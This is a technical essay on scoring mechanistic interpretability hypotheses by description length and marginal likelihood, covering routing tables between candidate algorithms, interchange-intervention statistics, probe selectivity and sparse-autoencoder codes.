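The marginal likelihood itself has no such gap if the router is treated as an unknown. When all three-way tables are equally plausible, each has a prior probability of $3^{-1000}$. If only one of them fits, averaging over all the tables gives the same 1,585-bit penalty as writing that table out. But the penalty would vanish if a researcher searched for the best table, declared it part of the hypothesis and averaged only over the error rate. Lotfi and colleagues describe the general problem, in which a prior concentrated on an overfitted solution gives a high marginal likelihood but poor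 predictions.

Chen and Chen proposed an extended BIC in 2008 for a related problem, the choice of a few relevant variables from a long list. With 1,000 candidate variables, there are 1,000 models with one variable and 499,500 models with two. BIC in effect treats all these models as equally plausible, which makes the two-variable models as a group about 500 times more plausible than the one-variable models. The extended criterion adds a penalty for the size of the group:

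$$\mathrm{EBIC}(M)=\log p(D\mid\hat\theta,M)-\frac d2\log n-\gamma\log\tau$$

Here τ is the number of models of the same size as M, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the researcher chooses. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary BIC, and setting γ = 1 gives every model size the same total prior probability.

The same idea applies to routers if we count the prompts a table sends to a second algorithm. With γ = 1, a table that sends 10 of 1,000 prompts there gets a penalty of 78 bits, because there are about $2^{78}$ ways to choose them. For 500 prompts, the penalty is 995 bits. Choosing three algorithms from a list of 20 adds only 10 bits, so the search over partitions matters much more than the search over candidates.

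In *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, Gerardos (2025) derives another penalty of this kind for discovering equations from noisy measurements. The researcher starts with a library of $n_0$ possible terms, and the penalty for each term in the equation is $\ln(n_0/p)$, where $p$ is the accepted risk of including a useless one. This penalty limits the risk to about $p$ because a useless term improves the log-likelihood by more than $x$ with a probability of at most about $e^{-x}$. The chance that at least one of $n_0$ useless terms does so is then at most about $n_0e^{-x}$, which equals $p$ when $x = \ln(n_0/p)$. With 100 terms and $p = 0.01$, the penalty is 9.2 per term, which BIC's penalty would reach only with 100 million observations. In tests on several simulated systems, the new criterion identified the exact equations more often than BIC or cross-validation.

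### How much evidence a million swaps provide

BIC also requires a sample size, and its derivation assumes that the observations are independent. With 1,000 prompts there are 999,000 swaps between different prompts, but each prompt appears in 1,998 of them. If the network processes one prompt in an unusual way, all 1,998 may fail for the same reason.

Setting n to 999,000 instead of 1,000 only doubles BIC's penalty, from 5 to 10 bits per parameter, but it affects the likelihood far more. If one hypothesis saves 0.01 bits per outcome relative to another, its advantage is 10 bits on 1,000 outcomes and almost 10,000 bits on 999,000. Treating dependent outcomes as independent can therefore make a negligible advantage look decisive.

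Suppose the 1,000 prompts are a random sample from a much larger set, and the network adds X and Y first on a share q of that set. As in the first section, a swap succeeds only if the network does this on both prompts, so the expected IIA is q². For an IIA of 70%, the estimate from all 999,000 swaps has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 0.05 percentage points if the swaps were independent. The swaps therefore give only as much information about IIA as roughly 550 independent ones would.

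In this example, a researcher could split the 1,000 prompts into 500 separate pairs, run one swap per pair and lose very little information. The outcomes would then be independent and n would be 500. Other quantities may depend on the swaps differently, so 500 pairs won't always be enough. A single n may not suit every parameter of one model. Each lexical weight in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula affects only a twentieth of the combinations of positions, whereas the positional weight affects all of them.

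### Averaging algorithms and routing between them

Bayesian methods offer another way to combine algorithms, which is easy to confuse with a combined model. Bayesian model averaging weights each hypothesis by its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_j P(M_j\mid D)\;p(y\mid x,M_j,D)$$

The weights represent uncertainty about which single hypothesis is right, and they usually concentrate on one hypothesis as data accumulate. They are the same for every input x, whereas the weights in a combined model depend on x.

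Suppose the network follows one algorithm on 510 of 1,000 independent swaps and another on the remaining 490, and each algorithm fails wherever the other succeeds. With the error model above and an error rate of one half for both, each additional success multiplies the likelihood by 27. The first algorithm has 20 more successes, so the odds in its favour are $27^{20}$, or more than $10^{28}$ to 1. Model averaging would give it almost all the weight, although it is right only 51% of the time. A posterior probability therefore can't be read as the share of inputs on which the network uses an algorithm.

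Rushing (2025), in *Peirce in the Machine*, compares model averaging with mixtures of experts and attributes the mixtures' better predictions to their greater capacity. Rushing measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. The paper considers mixtures on the real line that send each input to one of n experts, and proves that their VC dimension is at least nm if the experts come from a class that has VC dimension m and is unchanged by shifting its inputs. A weighted sum of n members of that class with constant weights has VC dimension at most about nm, up to logarithmic factors, and often much less. Because the two bounds are of similar size, they don't prove that mixtures always have more capacity.

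In one experiment, Rushing generated noisy data from polynomials of degree 1 to 5 and fitted them with straight lines. A weighted average of straight lines with constant weights is still a straight line, but a router can join several lines into a bent curve. Mixtures of two to four lines predicted new data at least as well as a Bayesian average of lines, with the largest advantage for polynomials of high degree. In a second experiment, with classifiers, averaging did only slightly better than chance once the boundary between the classes became complicated, while the mixtures remained accurate.

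Rushing regards the mixture's partition as a way of constructing new hypotheses, and expects the advantage to disappear if the Bayesian average includes suitable models. The experiment also shows a risk for interpretability, because a mixture can predict well without describing the mechanism. A single polynomial generated each dataset, yet several lines with a router predicted it well, including on new data. Anyone who took the fitted mixture for the mechanism would wrongly conclude that several linear processes each produced part of the data.

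### Priors and predictions

Lotfi and colleagues accept the marginal likelihood as a test of hypotheses fixed in advance but object to using it to predict how well a trained model will generalize. The marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, whereas generalization depends on the parameters after training.

One of their examples uses 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves up to order 9. They compared a model with all nine orders to one with only the first three. The larger model came much closer to the true curve, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller one. This is a Bayes factor of more than ten billion in favour of a model that can't represent the true curve. The larger model predicted better from about 50 points onwards, but its marginal likelihood didn't overtake the smaller model's until there were 297,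 because the product formula also counts the early predictions. The larger model's were poor because its prior allowed large high-frequency waves. With a prior that made those waves small, it did well at both small and large sample sizes.

The width of the prior can also change the result without changing any predictions. Suppose a researcher gives each of the 44 parameters in the formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues a uniform prior of width 10, then widens the priors to 1,000. If the narrower priors already covered all the well-fitting values, the fitted formula stays the same, but its marginal likelihood falls by 292 bits. Lotfi and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared 25 image classifiers using the Laplace approximation. Higher marginal likelihood went with higher test accuracy under a narrow prior, but the correlation became negative under wide priors, even though the width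 had little effect on accuracy. BIC leaves out the prior, but Robert and Rousseau point out that this is justified only in very large samples, where the prior hardly matters anyway.

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which omits the first m − 1 factors of the product:

$$\log p(D_m,\dots,D_n\mid D_1,\dots,D_{m-1},M)=\sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(D_i\mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1},M)$$

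This measure uses the omitted data only to fit the parameters and scores only the later predictions. With m = 85, it gave the order-9 model a clearly better score. It also correlated positively with the accuracy of the image classifiers for both narrow and wide priors.

Kirsch argues that this is close to cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. Fong and Holmes showed in 2020 that the full marginal likelihood equals a sum of cross-validation scores over every possible test set size, including those that leave almost nothing to train on. Kirsch also found that the first version of the image experiment had computed an ordinary validation loss by mistake. Lotfi and colleagues corrected the error and replied that it affected one panel of one figure and did not change the conclusion. In Kirsch's small regression experiment, the conditional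 measure identified the best of three models only after it had four fifths of the 500 training samples, and the full marginal likelihood did not identify it.

For routers, the conditional measure depends on which swaps researchers hold out. If the later swaps reuse the earlier prompts, the early swaps can fill in an arbitrary routing table, and the score no longer includes a penalty for it. If the later swaps use new prompts, the table has no entries for them, and only a routing rule can predict which algorithm applies.

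### Scoring mechanistic hypotheses

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses both criteria to choose between mechanistic models of chemical reactions, blood glucose and single neurons. A language model generates candidate equations, and the system weights them by their marginal likelihood, which it estimates by sampling or with BIC. It then selects the experiment for which the leading candidates' predictions differ most. Murphy evaluates the system on its predictions for new experiments rather than on whether it found the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can lead to similar predictions.

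Three published examples from the chemistry task, each after 15 experiments, show why the distinction matters. In one, the system found the correct law. In another, it found the correct law multiplied by three unnecessary factors and still passed the prediction test. In the third, the true law was a simple power of the concentration, but the system chose a more complicated formula that levels off at high concentrations, and it failed the test. The complexity penalty did not remove the unnecessary parts in either of the last two cases.

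Méloux and colleagues computed BIC from ordinary inputs and outputs, so its failure in their tests doesn't indicate how it would perform on the outcomes of interventions.

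## Whether the router's own description should count

A description length or marginal likelihood penalizes a router only if researchers count the router as part of the hypothesis. This choice can change a combined model's total by thousands of bits. One could argue for leaving the router out because it only assigns inputs to algorithms, and the algorithms provide the explanation. The main argument for including it is that a combined model makes no definite predictions without it.

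### What the algorithms predict without a router

Consider the swap with (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. There are seven algorithms for addition, counting the six candidates of Pîslar and colleagues and the trivial model. If someone knows only that the swapped part carries the intermediate variable of one of them, the output could be any of six numbers:

| The swapped part carries | Predicted output |
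|---|---|
| Z | 10 |
| Y | 11 |
| X, or Y + Z | 12 |
| X + Z | 13 |
| X + Y | 14 |
| X + Y + Z | 15 |

The list of algorithms leaves all six possibilities open, and the router has to pick one.

If the router adds nothing to the description length, it can also do the computation that the algorithms are supposed to describe. Suppose the router sorts the 1,000 prompts by their sum, so that all prompts in a cell have the same answer. Within a cell, swapping a part of the state that carries the whole sum or has no influence doesn't change the answer. The algorithm "the output is 11" therefore has perfect IIA on the prompts that add up to 11. With 28 such algorithms, the combined model fits every cell, although none of the algorithms describes any computation.

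Counting the router's description removes the apparent success. Listing each prompt's cell takes about 4.4 bits per prompt, as much as listing the answers. A rule that assigns each prompt to the cell X + Y + Z could replace the list, but then the router does the addition, and the combined model is the trivial model in a different notation.

### Naming a cell and finding one by chance

Counting the router also corrects for luck in the search for cells. Under the noise baseline, where each pair of inputs succeeds with probability p, the expected number E of perfectly consistent sets of size k among n inputs satisfies

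$$\log_2 E=\log_2\binom{n}{k}-\frac{k(k-1)}{2}\log_2\frac1p$$

The first term on the right is the code length, in bits, for naming one set among all sets of size k. The second is the number of bits that a perfect cell saves. Without the cell, the sender needs $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to report each pair that succeeds. If the receiver knows that every pair in the cell succeeds, the sender doesn't need to report any of its k(k−1)/2 pairs.

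The expected number is therefore 1 exactly where the cost of naming the cell equals the saving. Beyond that point, each additional bit saved halves the expected number. With 64 inputs and p = 0.9, the figures are:

| Cell size k | Bits to name the cell | Bits saved | Expected number under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54.1 | 28.9 | 40 million |
| 28 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 5.7 |
| 29 | 60.3 | 61.7 | 0.37 |
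| 35 | 60.3 | 90.4 | 0.0000000008 |

The full message is slightly longer with the cell of 28 inputs than without it. The cell appears to save 57 bits only if a researcher ignores the bits needed to name it. Noise alone would produce about six cells of that size on average.

*A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* (Bloem and de Rooij, 2018) uses the same two-step message to decide whether a large clique in a network is surprising. The message first names the clique and then describes the rest of the network without the clique's internal links. The rest must use the same code as the message without a clique, or the saving might not come from the clique. For the cell of 35 inputs, stating the size takes another 6 bits, which leaves a saving of 24 bits. By Grünwald's bound on compressing random data, the probability of saving that much by chance is below $2^{-24}$, or one in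 16 million.

This bound needs no further correction for the number of cells a researcher looked at. The name picks out one set from all those the search could have returned, so the name's length already accounts for the alternatives. Bloem and de Rooij make this argument for several cliques in the same network. But each new alignment map produces a new graph of successes and failures, so a researcher who tries ten maps and reports the best still has to correct for choosing among them.

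Others apply the same principle to large networks. *VoG* (Koutra, Kang and colleagues, 2014) includes a subgraph in the summary of a network only if it shortens the total description. *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) looks for small patterns that recur throughout a network and uses the same bound to convert the reduction in description length into a p-value.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts compared cells with a noise baseline in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020). They fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their algorithm determines how two words, such as "pugs" and "dogs", are related, then reverses the result if the sentence contains a negation. They ran about 7 million swaps at one location, covering every pair of 2,678 examples,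 and found perfectly consistent cells of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If half of all pairs succeeded at random, the expected number of cells with more than 20 examples would be below $10^{-8}$.

Naming the cell of 98 examples takes about 602 bits, and the cell saves 4,753 bits if p is 0.5. The conclusion doesn't depend much on p, because the cell would still save 722 bits if p were 0.9. The cell contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "pugs"), so describing it by its words might take fewer bits than listing its examples.

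A cell can save more bits than it takes to name and still give no information about the mechanism. An example is the cell of 32 Boolean inputs that is perfect even for an idle part. With p at about 0.56, which corresponds to that part's IIA, the cell saves 412 bits and takes only 61 to name. Bloem and de Rooij similarly warn that ruling out a random network doesn't confirm that a clique is meaningful.

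### Cells that contain failures

Most searches accept cells in which some pairs fail. The sender then can't leave out the pairs inside the cell, but can use a code suited to their higher success rate. If a share γ of the pairs in the cell succeed, the average saving per pair is the relative entropy between γ and p:

$$D(\gamma\,\|\,p)=\gamma\log_2\frac{\gamma}{p}+(1-\gamma)\log_2\frac{1-\gamma}{1-p}$$

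At γ = 1, $D(\gamma\|p)$ becomes $\log_2(1/p)$, the saving for a perfect cell. *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (Balister, Bollobás and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability that at least a share γ of N random pairs succeed by chance as about $2^{-N D(\gamma\|p)}$, apart from a factor that changes much more slowly with N. The expected number of noise cells meeting the threshold therefore still reaches 1 close to the point where naming a cell takes as many bits as it saves.

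They also prove that in a large random graph, the size of the largest such cell is almost certainly one of two consecutive whole numbers. Their simulations suggest that the formula is quite accurate for 50 or 100 nodes, so it is useful for tasks as small as the Boolean one.

With p = 0.9, each pair in a perfect cell saves 0.152 bits, but each pair in a cell at a 95% threshold saves only 0.024. Lowering the threshold to 95% also increases the largest cell that noise would produce among 64 inputs from 28 to more than 50. Combined models with different thresholds can therefore be compared directly by the bits they save, but not by their cell sizes.

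### The price of a table and the price of a rule

So far the router has specified one cell. In the addition task, a full routing table assigns each of 1,000 prompts to one of seven algorithms. Each entry takes $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81 bits, so the table takes about 2,807 bits.

For the rule that splits the prompts by the size of X, the description has to specify:

- the variable, one of three (1.6 bits)
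- two of the nine possible cut-off points (5.2 bits)
- one of seven algorithms for each of the three ranges (8.4 bits)

This comes to about 15 bits. The earlier figures of 1,585 and 7 bits were lower because they took the three algorithms as given.

The rule is about 185 times shorter than the table, but the sender also needs a few bits to say that the router is a rule of this form. A language with more forms of rule needs more bits for this, but a thousand forms would add only 10 bits, so the total would still be far shorter than the table.

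A table can be shorter than 2,807 bits if most prompts go to one algorithm, because the sender can use short codewords for the common entry. For example, a table that assigns 900 prompts to one algorithm and 100 to another takes about 470 bits, plus a few to name the algorithms.

### Does the router only state the scope of a claim?

Scientific claims usually hold within limits. Newton's laws fail near the speed of light, but people don't consider the restriction to low speeds a defect of the theory. On this view, the router specifies where each algorithm applies, and a careful researcher shouldn't be penalized for including those limits.

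Whether the scope needs bits depends on when researchers choose it. If they fix the inputs before running any swaps, the sender and receiver both know the scope, so it adds nothing to the message. Examples are the restriction to whole numbers from 1 to 10 and Li and colleagues' choice, before testing an alignment, to keep only the prompts that the network answers correctly. If researchers instead choose a cell because its swaps succeeded, its name contains information about the outcomes, so describing it takes bits. In the comparison with Newton's laws, the scope is a short rule with one variable and a rough limit, so counting its few bits would not have hurt the theory.

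The choice of inputs can determine which algorithms pass the test. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. It copies A to an intermediate neuron, copies that neuron's value to the output, and ignores B. A researcher claims that the network copies B to the output through the same neuron. If A and B are equal on every tested input, all the researcher's predictions are correct, including those for interventions on the neuron. But if A is 1 and B is 0, the researcher's algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

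Adding the condition "A equals B" takes only a few bits and makes the predictions correct again, but the algorithm still identifies the wrong cause. With all four inputs in the data, counting the condition favours the right algorithm, which needs no condition. With only the two original inputs, both algorithms fit perfectly and have the same length, so description length doesn't distinguish them. Researchers therefore still need to test a wider range of inputs, even if they count the router.

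### Does the cost vanish with enough data?

The router's description has a fixed length, so it matters less as the data grow. If the router takes 15 bits and the message takes a million, leaving out the router makes almost no difference to the total. Some researchers leave the decoder out of a sparse autoencoder's description length for this reason.

The argument is sound for a rule. Suppose the addition task used numbers from 1 to 100, which gives a million prompts. The rule would need about 22 bits instead of 15, because there are more cut-off points to choose from. A table would still need 2.8 bits per prompt, or 2.8 million bits in total.

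The objection is stronger if the data consist of swaps between all pairs, which are so numerous that even a table adds few bits per swap. But those swaps aren't independent. With one swap for each of 500 separate pairs, the outcomes take only 2,404 bits to encode without any explanation. The table alone is longer than that, so it can't reduce the total length however well the algorithms do, but a 15-bit rule could.

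This comparison treats the table as a list that covers every prompt. A few hundred independent outcomes are also too few to determine all the entries. A researcher could shorten the list to the prompts that matter most, but choosing them after seeing the outcomes would again take bits.

### Does the network already do the routing?

The description length of P = X + Y does not include GPT-2's weights, although the network needs them to compute the sum. If the network also determines which algorithm to use, one could argue that the description length should leave out the router's description as well.

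The comparison doesn't support leaving the router out completely. Researchers count the formula "X + Y" because the receiver needs it to make predictions, and the receiver needs the routing condition for the same reason. The case for omitting the routing table is stronger if the network contains a variable that determines the route. Researchers can then run the network normally on any prompt, read the variable and look up which algorithm applies. They no longer have to list the prompts, and the method also works for new ones.

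The message must still specify where the variable is and how to read it. In the addition task, a single direction in the state consists of 4,608 numbers, which at 10 bits each would take about 46,000 bits, far more than the table. This count is too high, as it is for alignment maps. Still, finding the variable replaces the bits needed to describe the table with the bits needed to describe a location. The receiver also needs access to the network's state on the unmodified prompt, which ordinary routing rules don't require.

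To justify leaving out the table, researchers would have to change the variable and see the network switch algorithms while the rest of its computation stays intact. Reading the variable isn't enough to show that it controls the route, because the network might store the size of X for some unrelated purpose.

For addition this takes two interventions at once, because all the algorithms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. On "2+5+4=", the rule predicts that the network adds X and Y first. A researcher could set the routing variable to the value that selects the other order, then replace the part that carries Y + Z with its value from "5+1+3=", which is 4. The output should be 2 + 4 = 6 if the network has switched, and should remain 11 if it hasn't, because the part for Y + Z should then have no influence. Pîslar and colleagues report no such routing variable, so their tables don't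 qualify for this exemption.

### Networks with a routing variable

The clearest example comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", asked for the capital of France, and told the model either to use the statement (correct answer "London") or to ignore it (correct answer "Paris"). After fine-tuning, the model answered correctly under both instructions for about 95% of the questions.

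They then learned a single direction in layer 16 by swapping its value between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Next, they removed the instruction and set the value by hand, to 6 for using the statement and −6 for ignoring it. The model still gave both correct responses for 83% of the questions. Because the two values were the same for every question, they couldn't have contained the answers. With the same direction, the figure was 73% in the version of the model that had not been fine-tuned on this task.

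Other evidence fits the idea that the network sets a route before it retrieves the answer. Swapping the outputs of the attention components in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch between the two kinds of answer, while the answers themselves depended on later layers, especially layer 24. Versions of the model that separated the two instructions more clearly along the direction also did better on the task (correlation 0.91).

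A researcher who combines the hypotheses "recall the fact" and "copy from the text" could describe the route with one direction and two values. But this doesn't explain how the network sets the value when a prompt has no instruction. When there is an instruction, a routing rule based on the instruction would be short anyway.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, set three conditions for a claim that a network selects between algorithms:

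1. The route changes when the type of problem changes, even if the format of the prompt stays the same.
2. The route stays the same when only the format changes.
3. Changing a specific part of the internal state changes the route more than it harms the answer.

In one experiment, networks trained from scratch learned to predict a number from example points. Different types of problem favoured different statistical methods, such as one that ignores most variables or one that resists outliers. A network's route was defined as the method whose answer came closest to its own. In a network with 306 million parameters, replacing part of the state with its value from another type of problem changed the route to the intended method in 73.8% of eligible cases. The answers kept 96.7% of their original quality.

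These numbers are weaker evidence for a switch than they look. Some method is always closest to the network's answer, even if the network uses none of them, so a changed route shows only that the answer moved. The high answer quality is also puzzling, because switching to a method unsuited to the problem should have noticeably increased the network's errors. Using the best single method for every problem gave an average error of 0.239, compared with 0.150 for choosing the right one for each problem. Zhang and Ma don't claim that the network contains a discrete router.

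Another risk is that a swap transfers the finished answer and only appears to change the route. *Test, then Route* (2026) addresses this for prompts with an if-then-else rule by using sources in which the condition and the answer word point to different outputs. A swap then shows whether a layer carries the result of the test or the answer. In six languages, layers that carry the test result appear in the middle of the network.

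Routing may also depend on something other than a direction in the state, such as attention patterns. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times. In these networks, swapping attention patterns between two runs changes whether a loop follows one step of a chain or two.

### Turning a table into a rule

Most combined models have no known routing variable. Li and colleagues offer a way to shorten the router anyway, by looking for a condition that describes the cells. Their procedure has four steps:

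1. Choose a task and keep the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for a variable of the proposed algorithm.
3. Run swaps between all pairs of a sample of inputs, and search for large sets in which at least 98% of pairs succeed in both directions.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to such a set. It can use features that the researcher has labelled or features from a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes the network's internal state into many features that are mostly inactive.

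The last step extends the table to make predictions for new inputs. If the cells came from noise, membership would have no pattern, and the classifier could do no better than guess from cell sizes.

The logic task, with the formula "(A and B) or C", shows the best possible outcome. For the location that tracks only C, the search divided the inputs into two sets by whether "A and B" is true. Swaps mostly succeeded within each set and failed between them. When "A and B" is true, the formula is true whatever C is, so success within that set is automatic, which makes the failures between the sets more informative.

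Li and colleagues then treated "A and B" as a separate variable. Alignment search found a location in layer 7 that carried it almost perfectly and one in layer 5 that carried it imperfectly. Repeating the procedure on the imperfect location separated the inputs by the value of A. They eventually recovered the whole algorithm, in which the network first computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C. This ruled out the equivalent algorithm "(A or C) and (B or C)". The condition that had separated the two sets of inputs became part of the algorithm, so the final explanation needs no router and also predicts the effects of swaps between the sets.

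The second task tests the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct uses a group's position to retrieve answers about the ten groups in a text. Among 512 prompts, 24% of pairs succeeded in both directions. The formula of Balister and colleagues suggests that the largest set meeting the 98% threshold would contain about eight prompts if those successes were scattered at random. The actual set consisted mostly of questions about the first, second, third and last groups. If the questions were spread evenly over the ten groups, about 200 of the prompts would be about those four groups.

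A classifier given only the group's position learned the rule that the hypothesis holds for those four positions. On unseen prompts that met this condition, IIA was 90%, and 81% of pairs succeeded in both directions. The 81% adds little information, because two independent swaps with a 90% chance of success would both succeed that often. The rule takes 10 bits, one for each position. A table for 512 prompts with 40% of them in the cell would take about 500 bits and would not apply to new prompts.

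A classifier that uses sparse autoencoder features did better than the position rule, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs succeeding in both directions. It also needs a longer description, which must specify the features, how to compute them and their weights. A fair comparison would have to include the bits in each description and the share of prompts each classifier accepts, since a stricter classifier can raise IIA by accepting fewer prompts.

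Li and colleagues infer from the classifier's success that the network represents the distinction between the two kinds of prompts. This is plausible, but the classifier only reads the network's state. Showing that the features determine the route would require changing them on a question about a middle group and checking whether the network starts to rely on position.

The third task tested a subspace for the language spoken in a city. Only about 10% of pairs succeeded in both directions, and the search isolated the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features predicted the partition for unseen cities with 90% accuracy, although its most important features were only weakly related to the languages. The router here resembles the one that sorts addition prompts by their sum, because assigning a city to its cell requires already knowing whether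 people there speak English or Spanish, which is what the subspace was meant to provide.

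## Description length in probes, sparse autoencoders and weight decompositions

The classifiers that Li and colleagues used to predict cells are probes. A large probe can score well by memorising its training labels, just as a router can fit by listing inputs. A dispute over this problem led to an early use of description length in interpretability, and researchers have since applied it to sparse autoencoders and weight decompositions.

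### Probes and random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the internal state of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

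A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, was only 4.5 points instead of 26. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons lowered accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, with almost no loss on the real ones. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, did not reliably help. As with the names in the Pythia experiments, testing on new sentences made of familiar words doesn't reveal this kind of memorising.

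Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the network's internal states. They used the prequential code and a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights explicitly:

$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$$

Here α is a prior over the weights θ, and β is a distribution over them that training adjusts to make the total description length as short as possible. The first term is the description length of the probe. If a weight's exact value hardly matters, its distribution can stay close to the prior, and encoding it then takes almost no bits. The code therefore avoids the inflated description lengths that alignment maps get when their weights are encoded at a fixed precision.

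The table compares real and random tags under the variational code. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before it takes any context into account.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 64% more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten.

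The accuracies at layer 0 make sense, because a random tag depends only on the word, whereas the real tag of a word such as "run" also depends on the sentence. But the probe has to store the random tag of each word separately, while real tags follow patterns that many words share. The variational code also prunes neurons that a probe doesn't need. At layer 0, it left 33 and 49 inputs to the probe's last two layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

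A second test compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. The trained network had the shorter variational code in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was the second layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The variational code there was 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one, but the prequential code was shorter for the trained network, at 55 kilobits compared with 65. A small difference can therefore depend on which code is used, just as it can depend on the choice of description language.

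Combining accuracy and complexity into a single total also fixes how many bits of complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues proposed examining the whole trade-off between the two instead. This avoids choosing an exchange rate, but it may not produce a single winner.

Control tasks have remained in use, despite doubts about what they measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its result on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. A network's state can identify the word, which determines the random tag, so some of the success may come from the state.

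The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the baseline for interpreting probe accuracy. Recent controls are also tailored more closely to the task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 50 probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, on average by 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

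The same idea would improve the noise baseline for routers. In the Boolean task, researchers could shuffle an algorithm's successes only among pairs of formulas of the same kind, such as those in which X makes no difference to the answer. The baseline would then include the successes that even an idle part of the network produces.

### Sparse autoencoders as codes

A sparse autoencoder approximates each internal state as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually look for the fewest active features at a given error. Ayonrinde and colleagues count bits instead. If $L_0$ of the $D$ features in the dictionary are active and each value takes $B$ bits, the code for one state takes at most about

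$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

bits, where $\log_2 D$ is the price of naming one feature. A larger dictionary may need fewer active features, but each takes longer to name.

For GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde and colleagues considered an existing autoencoder with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on an average token. With 7 bits for each value, plus the bits needed to name each active feature, this takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the state directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that a single feature is always enough. They give 13,993 bits for this one-hot code, but they got that figure by multiplying the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits for the feature's name. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006 bits. With this correction, the autoencoder still has the shortest code, but the one-hot code is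 shorter than sending the state directly.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the autoencoder loses 7% of the variance in the states and the other codes lose nothing. The difference matters a great deal, because a standard result on lossy compression shows that about $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07)$, or 1.92 bits per number, is enough to send the state with the same loss if the sender encodes many tokens together. That makes 1,473 bits per token, only 5% more than the autoencoder's 1,405. The autoencoder's figure is an upper bound, so its true advantage may be larger, but the short code in this example is little reason to believe in the features.

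The case for the features therefore depends more on a second requirement, independent additivity, which means people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. Ayonrinde and colleagues require candidates to satisfy it but don't measure it in bits.

They also trained autoencoders of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same error. Narrow dictionaries had features for small fragments of digits, while features in very wide ones resembled whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest code, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. They based these descriptions on samples of the features, not on a test with human raters.

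### When splitting a feature pays

Counting active features always rewards splitting. Suppose two features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder can represent them separately, or it can have three features that never occur together, for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second dictionary never has more than one of these active, so its average $L_0$ is lower whenever A and B sometimes coincide. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that it doesn't always have the shorter code:

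| Share of tokens with both A and B | Bits for two features | Bits for three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (as expected by chance) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 |

At these frequencies, the third feature shortens the code if A and B coincide more than about two and a half times as often as expected by chance. This rule assumes the sender encodes each feature separately. A joint code for A and B could use their correlation without a third feature, so the rule partly reflects the requirement that features be understandable on their own.

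*SAEBench* (2025), which evaluates over 200 sparse autoencoders, also describes sparsity as a flawed proxy for interpretability and finds trends that the usual measures miss. This supports the criticism of sparsity but doesn't test description length as the replacement. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures conciseness by the number of bits for the active features.

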